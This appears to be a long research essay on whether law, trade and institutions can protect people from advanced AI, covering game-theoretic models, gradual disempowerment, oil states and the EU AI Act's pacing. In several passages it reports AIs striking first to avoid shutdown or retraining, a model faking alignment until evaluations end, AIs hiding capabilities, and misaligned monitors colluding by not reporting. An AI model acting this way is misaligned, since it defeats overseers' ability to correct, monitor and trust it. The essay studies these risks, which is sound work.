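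It's also hard to tell how much of today's peace comes from law and how much from compassion, which AIs may lack. To separate the two, the author considers how societies treat people whom most others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. These groups often suffer badly, but the author thinks they would suffer much more without law, though he or she admits to not having studied the question closely.

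### Trade instead of war

Existing law already separates humans from AIs by treating an AI as its owner's property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein say they think this makes a war between humans and AIs more likely. They consider AIs that have goals people don't want, can anticipate what people will do, and are powerful enough to have some chance of escaping human control but not to be sure of winning a fight. The owner of such an AI will want to switch it off or retrain it, since a system that shares 80% of the owner's goals is worth more than one that shares 40%. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to strike first.

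Each side in the game has two choices. People can attack the AI, which includes shutting it down or retraining it, or leave it alone. The AI can try to disempower people permanently or leave them alone.

| | People leave the AI alone | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI leaves people alone | 3,000 each | AI 0, people 5,000 |
| AI attacks | AI 5,000, people 0 | 1,000 each |

Only the order of the payoffs matters. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 rather than 3,000 if the other side doesn't attack, and 1,000 rather than 0 if the other side attacks. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

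A right not to be deleted helps a little. In a second version of the game, an AI with this right gets 1,500 from obeying owners who make it work for them, more than the 1,000 it would get from fighting. People get 3,500. But a small change in the numbers can bring back the war, for instance if the AI got only 900 from obeying. Oddly, being kinder also makes people less safe under this arrangement, because leaving the AI alone gives it a chance at the 5,000. People also couldn't credibly promise to honour the right once the AI was growing stronger.

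Salib and Goldstein propose that humans and AIs make ordinary contracts rather than a peace treaty, because if an AI broke the treaty and won, no court would be left to enforce it. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes. A dispute over one such contract is small enough for a court to handle, so if either side cheats, the court can order it to pay. War would end all future deals of this kind, so the contracts give each side more to lose by attacking.

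Invented numbers can illustrate this. In the table, an AI gains 2,000 more by attacking peaceful people than by leaving them alone. Suppose trade with them is worth 250 a year to the AI, and it values each year's trade 10% less than the previous year's. All its future trade is then worth 250 ÷ 0.1, or 2,500, so the AI gains more from peace. If trade were worth only 150 a year, the total would be 1,500, and the AI would gain more by attacking.

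Even with trade worth 250 a year, an AI that expects people to attack does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. In this example, trade makes peace possible, but each side also has to believe that the other will choose peace. Salib and Goldstein think law helps here as well, by giving millions of people and AIs a shared expectation of how everyone will behave.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights corporations already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They think AIs probably don't need political rights. Hanson worries about giving AIs the vote, since a large group of newcomers in a democracy could vote away the laws that protect everyone else. Property rights would also make punishment effective, because an AI that has money can lose it. Giving AIs property might make them more dangerous, but Salib and Goldstein think the incentives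 for peace outweigh this risk.

Salib and Goldstein admit that the argument has a limit. An AI that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. Because of comparative advantage, they expect AIs to reach that stage later than many people think. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend operating. Similarly, AI labour might become so valuable that AIs would leave less valuable work to people.

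Salib and Goldstein's model treats all AIs as a single player, just as many models of war treat each country as one. They suggest that this may be realistic, since millions of copies of the first human-level AI might share the same goals and act together. That would weaken the argument on LessWrong, which depends on there being many AIs that fear one another.

### Building AI that obeys the law

The AIs in both arguments obey the law because doing so benefits them. Developers could instead try to build AI that obeys the law even when it doesn't benefit. O'Keefe and colleagues argued in 2025 for law-following AI, which refuses to act illegally even when its user or owner orders it to. If a company director told an accounting agent of this kind to forge an invoice, it would refuse.

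In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) gives an example of why this already matters. A founder hires three AI agents instead of staff and leaves them unsupervised. One copies data from websites, possibly violating their terms of use. Another borrows ideas from patents. The third writes sales forecasts that may be optimistic enough to count as fraud. The agents aren't legal persons, and it may be difficult to hold the founder responsible for what they did on their own. But each agent either obeyed or broke the law, so Kolt calls such agents subjects of law in practice.

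The field of legal alignment, which Kolt, Caputo and colleagues set out in a 2026 paper, aims at "designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles, and methods". This includes obeying existing laws and respecting the values that keep legal institutions legitimate. In one approach, from *Learning societal values from law as part of an AGI*, people still write the laws, and AI is trained on how lawyers and courts interpret them. That training would matter because many laws are less clear than the ban on forgery. For example, a driver must take "reasonable care", so an AI that drives has to predict what a court would think reasonable on an icy road.

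Suppose an agent could gain £10,000 by copying a rival's trade secrets. The fine is £50,000, but only one offender in ten gets caught, so the expected fine is £5,000. An agent that obeys only because it fears the fine will copy the secrets, but one that treats the law as a duty won't, even if nobody could ever find out. Such a duty would also bind an AI that had no property to lose.

To tell the two agents apart, a developer could offer the same illegal shortcut many times, changing the size of the reward, who gives the order and whether anyone seems to be watching. An agent that breaks the law only when nobody seems to be watching obeys out of fear. But a capable agent may realise it is being tested. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately made a misaligned version of its model Claude. The model reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned until it had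 passed its evaluations. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence of how a very capable AI will behave when it really could get away with a crime.

A reader of Hanson's post asked why developers who could make AIs value obedience to the law wouldn't give them other good values too. The law has the advantage that people have already written it down and courts settle disputes about what it means. But training an AI to respect the law still means giving it a value, so law-following AI conflicts with part of Hanson's original claim by requiring AIs to share at least one value with people. Kolt adds that people didn't write today's law with superhuman agents in mind, and that such agents may come to help write and enforce it.

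### When people have leverage

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni (2026) builds a mathematical model to test how long trade and law could protect people from an AI that doesn't care about them. In the model, people and AI bargain over how to divide a fixed stock of resources, such as land, energy and materials. Mohseni asks when the outcome leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other, which for people means better off than before AI.

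The *human share* is the fraction of all resources that people get. People need a certain share to live as well as they did before AI, and that share may be quite small if AI has made resources more productive. Sustaining the human labour and institutions that the AI relies on also requires a certain share. The AI's *independence* is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without that human support, from 0 (it could produce nothing) to 1 (it would lose nothing). Its *cost of conflict* is the fraction of its maximum possible output that it would lose if bargaining broke down.

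Call the share people need *h*, the share that sustains their work *m*, and the AI's independence θ. For an AI that doesn't care about people, a deal that benefits both sides exists only when

θ < 1 − (the larger of *h* and *m*)

Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive for people. In the version of the model Mohseni uses for his calculations, people then need a tenth of the total to match their old welfare, so *h* is 0.1. If sustaining human labour and institutions takes a fifth of the total, *m* is 0.2, and the AI's independence must be below 0.8.

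Suppose the AI could produce 100 units if it had all the resources and full human support. If it gives people a fifth of the resources, it produces 80. With an independence of 0.7, it would produce only 70 alone, so it gains from the deal. But if its independence is 0.85, it would produce 85 alone and has no reason to give people anything. Offering them a tenth wouldn't make the deal worthwhile, because people could live on that but couldn't sustain the work the AI wants from them.

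The condition doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. An AI ten times as capable would produce ten times as much both with and without people's help, so the comparison stays the same. On this measure, an extremely capable AI that still needed people to make its chips would be safer than a weaker one that didn't.

At full independence, the AI gains nothing from people's help, so people can stay above their old standard of living only if the AI would lose enough by fighting them. Leaving them a tenth means giving up 10 of its 100 units. The AI does better to fight if it would lose 5 units in a conflict, but to leave people alone if it would lose 15. A good deal is therefore possible only if γ, the share of output the AI would lose in a conflict, exceeds *h*, which is 0.1 here. Capability does matter for this condition, because sabotage that destroys 15 units is a serious threat to an AI that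 produces 100 but a minor one to an AI that produces 1,000.

People's two kinds of leverage add together. In the example, no trade was possible at an independence of 0.85, but if the AI would also lose a tenth of its output in a conflict, it would again prefer a deal to a fight.

A good deal is possible under these conditions, but people may still get a worse one. In the example, the AI can't give people less than a fifth without losing their help, and a fifth is more than they need. Suppose instead that a twentieth is enough to keep people working. An AI with all the bargaining power could then offer them only that much. If people would lose half their old welfare in a breakdown, they would accept and end up with about 62% of the welfare they had before AI, even though trade was peaceful and no one broke the law.

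Mohseni tried more than 16,000 combinations of parameter values. A good agreement was possible in 62% of them, but bargaining produced one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't probabilities, but they show that bargaining power can leave people worse off well before AI stops needing them.

The same reasoning limits the argument from comparative advantage. The surgeon's secretary keeps his job only if his work is worth more to her than it costs to employ him. Mohseni mentions the horses and mules of the United States, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles arrived. A horse could pull a plough as well as ever, but farmers had better uses for the land that grew its feed.

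### Who enforces the law

Defenders of shared law might answer that courts and police will protect people even after they lose their bargaining power. Mohseni replies that institutions can do this only by deterring the AI from robbing people or by binding it in some other way. If the AI is much stronger than people, only another AI or a constraint inside the AI itself can enforce the law. Such a constraint is a form of alignment. If another AI enforces the law, people depend on how that AI treats them, so the question becomes whether the enforcer is aligned.

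Enforcement also has to offset the advantage that misaligned AIs have in competition. Suppose that aligned AIs give people a tenth of what they have, while misaligned AIs give nothing and so grow faster. If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and confiscate half of what each one has, misaligned AIs lose 25% on average, more than the tenth that aligned AIs give up, and they die out. If monitors catch only one in ten, the average loss is 5%, and misaligned AIs spread.

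The monitors might come from the same population of AIs they watch. Misaligned monitors don't report anyone, so detection gets worse as misaligned AIs become more common. With the numbers above, the system would recover if fewer than 60% of AIs were misaligned, and beyond that the misaligned ones would take over. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch. This would be hard if every AI capable of the job came from the same few companies.

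A law that people and AIs agree on now might not hold later. A country that leads in AI can't easily bind itself to share its gains with a neighbour, and an AI whose power is rising faces the same problem with people. In Mohseni's model, people can halt the AI's further development while they are still strong enough. They will do so if they expect a later deal to leave them with less than they have now, even if both sides could have gained by continuing under a promise that held. Salib and Goldstein think trade avoids this problem because both sides keep gaining from it. In Mohseni's model, however, these gains shrink to nothing as the AI becomes independent.

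Making the AI care somewhat more about people can make such halts more common. In one of Mohseni's examples, people halted development at a loss to both sides in 65% of cases when the AI didn't care about them at all, and in 86% of cases when its alignment was 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The more caring AI had already given them a better deal, so they had more to lose by continuing development. These halts disappeared only when alignment rose slightly above 0.995.

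To decide when to stop an AI, people also need to know how capable it has become. If they would halt any AI they knew was highly capable, even a well-meaning AI may have a reason to hide its abilities. Mohseni therefore advises people not to base the decision on capability alone. He also wants them to develop ways to commit AI to future terms while they can still halt its development, because later terms will reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. This advice about timing is probably the most useful lesson for lawmakers who favour a shared law, since a property right that people secure while AI still needs them is more likely to last than one they ask for afterwards.

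### What defenders can reply

Much of Mohseni's analysis treats AI as a single party, and defenders of Hanson's view can object that this leaves out their main mechanism, which is AIs' fear of each other. In the LessWrong essay, AIs punished robbers because they feared being robbed next, not because they cared about people. Mohseni assumes that the damage people can do to an AI becomes trivial as it grows more capable, but the damage other AIs can do would grow with their own capability. The losses from conflict might then stay above a tenth of the AI's output indefinitely.

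Mohseni considers competition between AIs for human partners. It raises the share people get, but by no more than their help is worth, so it doesn't protect people whom no AI needs. He doesn't model AIs that punish robbery to keep their own property safe, which is a real gap in his case against shared law. Whether such punishment would save people depends on there being many AIs with separate interests, and on those AIs believing that if humans were robbed, they would be in danger too. The settlers' example suggests that they might not believe this.

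Defenders can also question how much an AI would want. Mohseni calculates how much weight a fully independent AI must give to people's welfare, relative to its own goal, to leave them as well off as before. If people need a tenth of resources, the weight must be at least 0.61 when the AI's capability is 10 on his scale, 0.94 when it is 100, and 0.99 when it is 1,000. The exact figures depend on arbitrary units, but the required alignment approaches perfection as capability grows because he assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, in the sense that extra resources become ever more valuable to a more capable AI relative to their value to people.

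If that assumption is false, the requirement is much less strict. When Mohseni removed it, the typical required weight fell from 0.98 to 0.51 among the cases where AI was most independent and people were weakest. The requirement also stays short of perfection if AI raises the productivity of people's resources as fast as that of its own. Mohseni agrees that an AI that could get everything it wanted without touching anything people have would leave them no worse off.

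But people may want more than food and housing. If they also want to be able to correct the AI, it must be at least partly aligned, even if its goals are modest, because correction would interfere with those goals. The more effective people's oversight is, the more reason the AI has to resist it. People who want to steer their institutions need this kind of control, though Hanson's retirees can do without it.

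Mohseni also assumes, but doesn't show, that AI will become more independent of people. AI would no longer need people if it could do all human work and robots could run the whole supply chain for computing. But new tasks for people might keep appearing. Nobody knows which will happen, so Mohseni suggests tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI needs still depends on people. This would be a better warning sign than test scores, because a system can become very good at mathematics while still needing people to repair its power lines.

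AI may also never pursue goals of its own and just do what its owners ask. The rest of the population would then be bargaining with whoever controls it, and would depend on how much those people care about everyone else. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls the computing that AI needs. Even with no alignment, that group stays above its old standard of living until AI's independence passes 0.92. The other 95%, who have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict, already need an alignment of 0.81 to do the same when independence is 0.5. Law-following AI would give them some protection because it would refuse illegal orders from the people in control, but it would stop refusing if those people changed the law to make the orders legal.

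## The case that governments stop serving people they do not need

A law protects people only while those in power have some reason to keep it. In a democracy, one reason is that voters can remove a government that ignores them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that another reason may matter more, which is that governments need people to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and staff government offices. If AI takes over these roles, governments could drift away from serving people, even if nobody intends it and each AI system does what its users ask.

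The paper calls this gradual disempowerment because people would lose influence step by step, in the economy, the state and culture, without a sudden seizure of power. A deliberate seizure is a separate danger, though it would probably be easier in a state that had already stopped needing its people.

### What a state needs from people

People keep a state responsive partly through deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because the state needs them. A government that wants the trains to run has to pay drivers enough that they turn up, whether or not they vote. Kulveit and colleagues think this pressure is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state without it. Dictatorships face it too, since they need people who are willing to work even for the secret police.

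Taxes give a government a financial interest in its people. Suppose it spends £30,000 to train a nurse, who then pays £2,000 a year more in tax over a thirty-year career. The treasury gets £60,000 back, so it gains by running nursing schools. If AI and robots do the nursing, the treasury taxes the company that owns them instead, and gets nothing back for training a nurse. A minister might still fund the training out of kindness or to win votes, but would no longer have a financial reason to do so.

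A government that needs soldiers and police can't badly mistreat the families they come from, and they can refuse its orders. When hardliners tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991, elite Soviet units held back from storming the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will want to replace human operators with AI, which is faster and may be cheaper, and raises the question of whether AI weapons could allow disobedience. Law-following AI could refuse an illegal order, but a government that wanted obedience probably wouldn't buy it.

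AI could also help police spot a protest while its organisers are still planning it. That would weaken the threat of unrest, which people have kept as a last resort for influencing a government.

Judges and officials soften the law as they apply it. A benefits clerk can help a claimant whose form arrives a day late. If AI drafts the statutes, interprets them and decides the claims, people lose the benefit of that discretion. The law may also become too complex for them to follow without an AI of their own.

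Governments still have good reasons to automate all this. They will fear falling behind rival states, and AI can work more cheaply and consistently than officials, without taking bribes or building a power base. Crime might fall and public services improve while voters lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet their basic needs or would live under a state that treated them as an obstacle.

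### When discussion looks like delay

The change could begin in a government office as an attempt to save time. Suppose a planning department's AI recommends a decision in two minutes, and a committee then discusses it for three weeks. The committee nearly always agrees with the AI, so managers come to see the three weeks as waste and drop the meeting for routine cases. After some years, hardly anyone in the department can tell a bad recommendation from a good one, so dropping the remaining meetings makes sense too. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions will come to treat human deliberation as inefficient in this way. Elections and official sign-offs would continue, but fewer of the officials signing would be able to reach a different decision.

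Sahoo puts the loss of skill into an equation. If *C* is people's capacity to challenge the AI's decisions, and *D* is the share of decisions that involve no human deliberation, then

next year's *C* = this year's *C* × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

An institution that delegates all its decisions loses 17% of its capacity a year and has less than half left after four years. One that delegates half its decisions and keeps its staff practiced at making them loses 4% a year, so the same decline takes about 17 years. In Sahoo's simulations, recovery becomes unrealistic after about 18 years, or about 25 if the institution adds safeguards such as a formal way to contest decisions.

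These dates aren't evidence, because Sahoo borrowed the rates of loss from research on outsourcing and fading skills. The equation also has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can never rise. Real governments sometimes rebuild lost skills. Britain, for example, set up an in-house digital service in 2011 after years of leaving much of its computing to contractors. The planning department could maintain its staff's skills by having them decide a sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer. Sahoo recommends something similar on a larger scale, with governments reserving some major decisions for people even when that is slower.

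### The shell game

People often reply to the argument about disempowerment that some other part of society will step in, but that part is also coming to need people less. Jan Kulveit calls this reply a shell game, after the street trick in which the pea is always under a different cup. Each version of the reply is reasonable alone. One is that if workers lose their wages, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Another is that if the state stops responding to people, a democratic culture will restrain politicians. A third is that if AI-made media weaken that culture, the state can regulate those media, or people can pay for something better.

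A state funded by people's taxes depends on their work and cooperation, but a basic income funded by taxes on AI would make people depend on the state instead. Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistribution therefore makes it more important for the state to stay responsive, while giving it new power over people. A government could threaten to cut payments to a town that votes against it.

Influence also spreads from one system to another. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes. A haulage company that had replaced its drivers with AI could likewise fund a campaign against taxes on AI, and winning would leave it with more money for the next campaign. Culture used to offer some protection, because ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to die out too. AI systems could keep producing and spreading such ideas no matter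 how much they harmed the people who believed them.

The shell-game charge is fair against anyone who says a system will protect people without explaining why it would keep serving them. But it doesn't show that every such system would fail at once. If employers stopped needing most people in 2035 but the state still depended on them until 2045, voters would have ten years to act through the state. The links between the systems can also help people. Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, wonders in the discussion of his *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* why three systems that start out serving people fairly well wouldn't keep one another that way.

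Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related objection that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow things down, especially organised resistance. His examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. But both cases also support Kulveit, because they suggest that resistance is more likely to work while people's labour is still needed. The writers had bargaining power because the studios couldn't yet replace them. The British government used soldiers to put down the Luddites, and it would have worried less about its forces sympathising with them if those forces had been machines.

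### Why rulers gave people the vote

The argument assumes that rulers share power when they need people or fear them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) offers a theory of how fear of revolution led elites to extend the vote in the nineteenth century. An elite threatened by revolution can promise poor people money, but it can stop paying once the unrest dies down. Giving them the vote makes the promise believable because it changes who decides on future payments.

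Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful revolution would be worth 100 to the poor and has a 50% chance of succeeding, so an attempt is worth 50. The elite offers 10 a year, but everyone expects it to pay only for the two years in which people are angry enough to revolt. The offer is therefore worth 20, so the poor revolt. If they had the vote, they could expect ten years of payments, worth 100, and they would accept. Now suppose AI policing cuts the chance of success to 2%. An attempt is then worth only 2, so the elite can prevent a revolt with a single payment and never has to share power.

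The theory fits the timing of some reforms. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* recounts how democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands followed the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany. These cases are useful because the unrest began abroad, so the reforming governments hadn't caused it. But fear doesn't explain every extension of the vote. New Zealand gave it to women in 1893 without facing a revolution. The economists Lizzeri and Persico argued in 2004 that much of Britain's elite wanted a wider electorate because politicians would then spend more on public services and less on favours.

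Acemoglu and Robinson's theory is also about granting the vote, and taking it away is harder. A government that cancels an election needs judges, officials and police to cooperate. AI could reduce that need too, but people in established democracies start with more protection than the poor had in 1848.

Military service is less closely tied to rights. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after conscripting millions of them. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, when men too young to vote were fighting in Vietnam. But Prussia conscripted young men for much of the nineteenth century under an electoral system that gave the votes of the rich far more weight, and the Soviet Union had a large conscript army without free elections.

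Mass armies have also been shrinking for decades. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and found that railways made huge armies practical, while precise long-range weapons later made them less desirable. Britain and the United States ended conscription decades ago and kept universal suffrage. This is good evidence against a simple version of Kulveit's argument, though both countries still needed their people as workers and taxpayers.

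### What oil states show

Oil states come closest so far to governments that can do without their people's work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. Oil money may let a government keep taxes low, hand out favours and pay for stronger security forces. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine have extended the idea to AI, which they call the "intelligence curse". According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), they suggest that every industry could come to resemble oil drilling if owners can use AI instead of workers.

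Countries with oil differ from other countries in many ways, so Ross's comparison can't show by itself that oil is the cause. Kevin Tsui came closer to isolating oil's effect in *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011) by using the timing and size of oil discoveries. He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, put a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its trend after three decades.

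Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals was not associated with more authoritarian rule, and in many of their tests was associated with more democracy. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that oil wealth began to make moves to democracy less likely only in the 1970s, when governments took control of their oil from foreign companies and kept more of the money. If they are right, the harm comes from money that reaches rulers directly, and taxes on a few AI companies could provide the same kind of money.

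This evidence is mostly about dictatorships that fail to become democracies. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found a large oilfield off its coast in 1969, and it has remained one. Its government puts oil revenue into a fund and aims to spend only the expected return. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay high taxes, so Norway is not an example of a government that no longer needs its people.

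An automated state would be more dangerous than an oil state in one respect, because AI could replace soldiers. Oil money can only hire them, and even the richest oil rulers have had to worry about their armies. But the comparison also exaggerates a government's freedom. A company that runs data centres can lobby parliament or threaten to move abroad, which an oilfield can't do, so the government might end up answering to the company.

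Oil states also treat the people they don't need better than the argument might suggest. Saudi Arabia and Oman, for example, provide their citizens with public healthcare and schooling. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty", but it is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Qatar is harder to reconcile with the argument, because its economy runs on migrant workers, who have much weaker rights than its citizens, while the citizens, a small minority of residents, receive generous benefits.

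Being useful hasn't protected Qatar's migrant workers much, because employers can replace any one of them and the government can send them home. Rulers apparently also look after people they consider their own and people who could cause them trouble. This weakens the prediction that people will become poor once the state stops needing their work. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants a say in government, since Qatar's citizens have few ways to stop a ruler from cutting their benefits.

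### Who would still have power

In notes he describes as very rough, Davidson agrees that a state has less incentive to look after citizens whose work has no economic value, and that power could pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials. He doubts that this small group would lose power too, unless AI is misaligned. People would still own the AI and collect its income. A president with an honest and highly capable AI could ask it whether his policies would make him lose his position. Only a few states and companies lead in AI, and they deal with one another repeatedly, so Davidson expects them to cooperate to some extent. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

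In a comment on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit replied that Davidson overestimates how much control leaders have over their organisations. AI that works for a tax office will serve the office rather than the person nominally in charge, who may end up approving whatever the AI proposes. For example, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects Britain's taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say over it.

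Another reader objected that kings hadn't lost their power so quietly. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II was deposed. This history supports the objection and suggests that leaders who see they are losing power will fight to keep it. But some might not mind enough to fight. One commenter imagines people accepting a deal that gives them a century of wealth and power, after which their AI takes over. Anyone who refused would then have to compete with those who had accepted.

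Most people lose their influence in both versions, so the dispute matters less to them than it might seem. In Davidson's version, though, identifiable people are still in charge, and others can try to persuade or replace them.

### Would a loyal AI be enough?

Davidson also suggests that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests. It could do things few citizens can do today, such as reading a 900-page bill overnight, warning its user that one clause ends appeals against benefit decisions, and finding 40,000 other people whom the clause would hurt.

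But companies and governments would build most of these systems, and the systems may not be loyal to the people who use them. Davidson tried to make the strongest case against his own view. He imagined a market in which people prefer AI that flatters them and their political side, companies supply it, and hardly anyone hears the warnings. He found this story more convincing than he had expected but still didn't think the threat was very large. AI has to be truthful where people can check it, and he thinks that honesty might well carry over to other subjects. Even honest advice may not be enough, since political leaders already regularly choose bad advisers.

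People also have to be able to act on a warning. Suppose everyone's AI helps to organise a general strike in one afternoon. If people do 80% of the country's work, the government has to negotiate within days, but if they do 5%, it can wait. Loyal AI would therefore help most while the state still needs people. Owning the AI systems that do the work could protect people for longer than having an AI that only gives advice, because they could withdraw those systems' labour as workers now withdraw their own.

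### Voting protections in early

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, answers worries about disempowerment by saying that humans will "retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". Kulveit and colleagues agree that elections might well continue but doubt that they would keep changing what governments do. A better reply is that voters should use their power now to set up lasting protections. The paper on token taxes recommends that governments pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to. Mohseni's model also supports acting early, because in it people get better terms while AI still needs them.

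Davidson suggests using taxes on AI to give everyone some capital, which they would have to invest by law and could spend only the returns from. Someone with £200,000 earning 4% above inflation would have £8,000 a year without the government having to vote for it each time. But a commenter on his notes points out that she would be more exposed than a worker, who could still earn a wage if she lost her savings. Someone living on capital might have nothing left if she lost it, so she would depend heavily on the state respecting her property.

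Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has protected the principal of a fund built from oil revenue, and residents have received a yearly dividend since 1982. When oil revenue fell, the governor cut the 2016 dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court allowed it. The fund survived, which suggests that protections last longer when they don't depend on politicians approving new payments every year.

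By the same reasoning, some of the strongest protections would keep the state dependent on people. A constitution could require human officers to authorise any use of force against citizens, or a human jury to convict in serious cases. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The greater the disadvantage a limit creates, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and countries that accept the disadvantage may fall behind those that don't. This problem is serious for armies but much less so for courts, because keeping juries is unlikely to make a country lose a war.

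### What would tell the two sides apart

Davidson thinks a gradual problem leaves people time to respond, because they can watch it develop and use AI to help them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose the means to correct it as it develops. Falling wages alone wouldn't show which view is right, since both sides expect AI to replace a great deal of human work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only when people have little influence and no realistic way to regain it.

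The most useful evidence will come when people try to take a decision back from AI. Suppose voters elect a government that has promised to return benefit decisions from AI to human officials. If it does so within its term, voters still have control. If ministers could make the change but don't, because they no longer need to care what voters want, power has become concentrated, as Davidson expects. If voters and ministers both want the change but the department can't make it, perhaps because no one there still knows how to decide benefit cases, Kulveit's stronger claim looks right.

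Researchers could also compare countries, since Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds. They could check whether policy follows changes in public opinion less closely where governments get more of their revenue from AI companies than where they still rely on income tax. If policy followed opinion less closely even in established democracies with unchanged electoral rules, that would support Kulveit's premise in a way that evidence from oil states can't.

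Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking AI's share of the economy and its role in courts, policymaking and security forces. Sahoo suggests counting how often people challenge AI recommendations. That count is hard to interpret alone, because people also challenge recommendations less often when the recommendations improve. An office could learn more by putting deliberate errors in a few test cases and recording how many its staff catch, and whether anyone with authority then corrects them.

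## The case for slowing AI down, and what governments have done so far

People who want lasting protections against AI have good reason to seek them early, while AI still depends on people and governments still need people's work. But legislatures take years to pass a major law, and officials and courts take longer to apply it. The gap that opens when technology changes faster than the rules that govern it is called the pacing problem. Governments could narrow the gap by passing and applying laws more quickly, but many people who work in AI, including the heads of some leading companies, want to narrow it by slowing AI development.

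### Too early, then too late

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described the underlying dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily redirect a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so many people rely on the technology that it is hard to redirect. In 1905 a city council could have kept cars out of the centre with one by-law, but few councillors foresaw smog and traffic jams. By 1965 everyone could see the smog, but thousands of families had bought houses they could reach only by car.

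That council had sixty years to learn, but with AI the two stages may be only a few years apart. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. Slowing AI would give people more time to see what it does while they can still change course.

### Forty months and ten doublings

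The European Union's AI Act is the best test of how far law lags behind AI, because it was the first broad law on AI from a major government. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The draft dealt mainly with uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and hardly mentioned general-purpose models. Legislators were still debating it when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and they had to add rules for the models behind ChatGPT. The Act came into force in August 2024, about 40 months after the proposal.

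Most of the EU AI Act's duties began later still. The Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models only from August 2026. The rules on high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, were due that month too, but the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules.

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its high-risk rules apply from December 2027, 40 months later. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it would double ten times in that period, increasing by a factor of 1,024. AI that could handle a one-hour task in August 2024 would handle a task of about 1,000 hours, or half a working year, by December 2027. The postponement of the rules accounts for 16 of the 40 months, or four of the ten doublings.

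The same sum works for other speeds. If a rule takes *T* months and AI's task length doubles every *d* months, task length grows by a factor of 2 to the power *T*/*d* while people wait for the rule:

| Time needed to make the rule | Doubling every 4 months | Every 8 months | Every 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
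| 40 months | 1,024 times | 32 times | 5.7 times |

Only the ratio of the two times matters, so halving the speed of AI helps as much as halving the time it takes to legislate. A government that did both would cut the 1,024 to less than 6.

Laws don't go out of date in proportion to AI's progress, even when the length of tasks AI can complete rises a thousandfold. A duty to check hiring software for bias makes as much sense for a good program as for a poor one, but rules that depend on what AI can do at a given moment go out of date much faster. In *The closing window for AI governance*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that the EU's AI Act was slow to pass, taking over three years, but may also have come too soon, tying Europe to an approach that will be hard to amend if AI develops differently.

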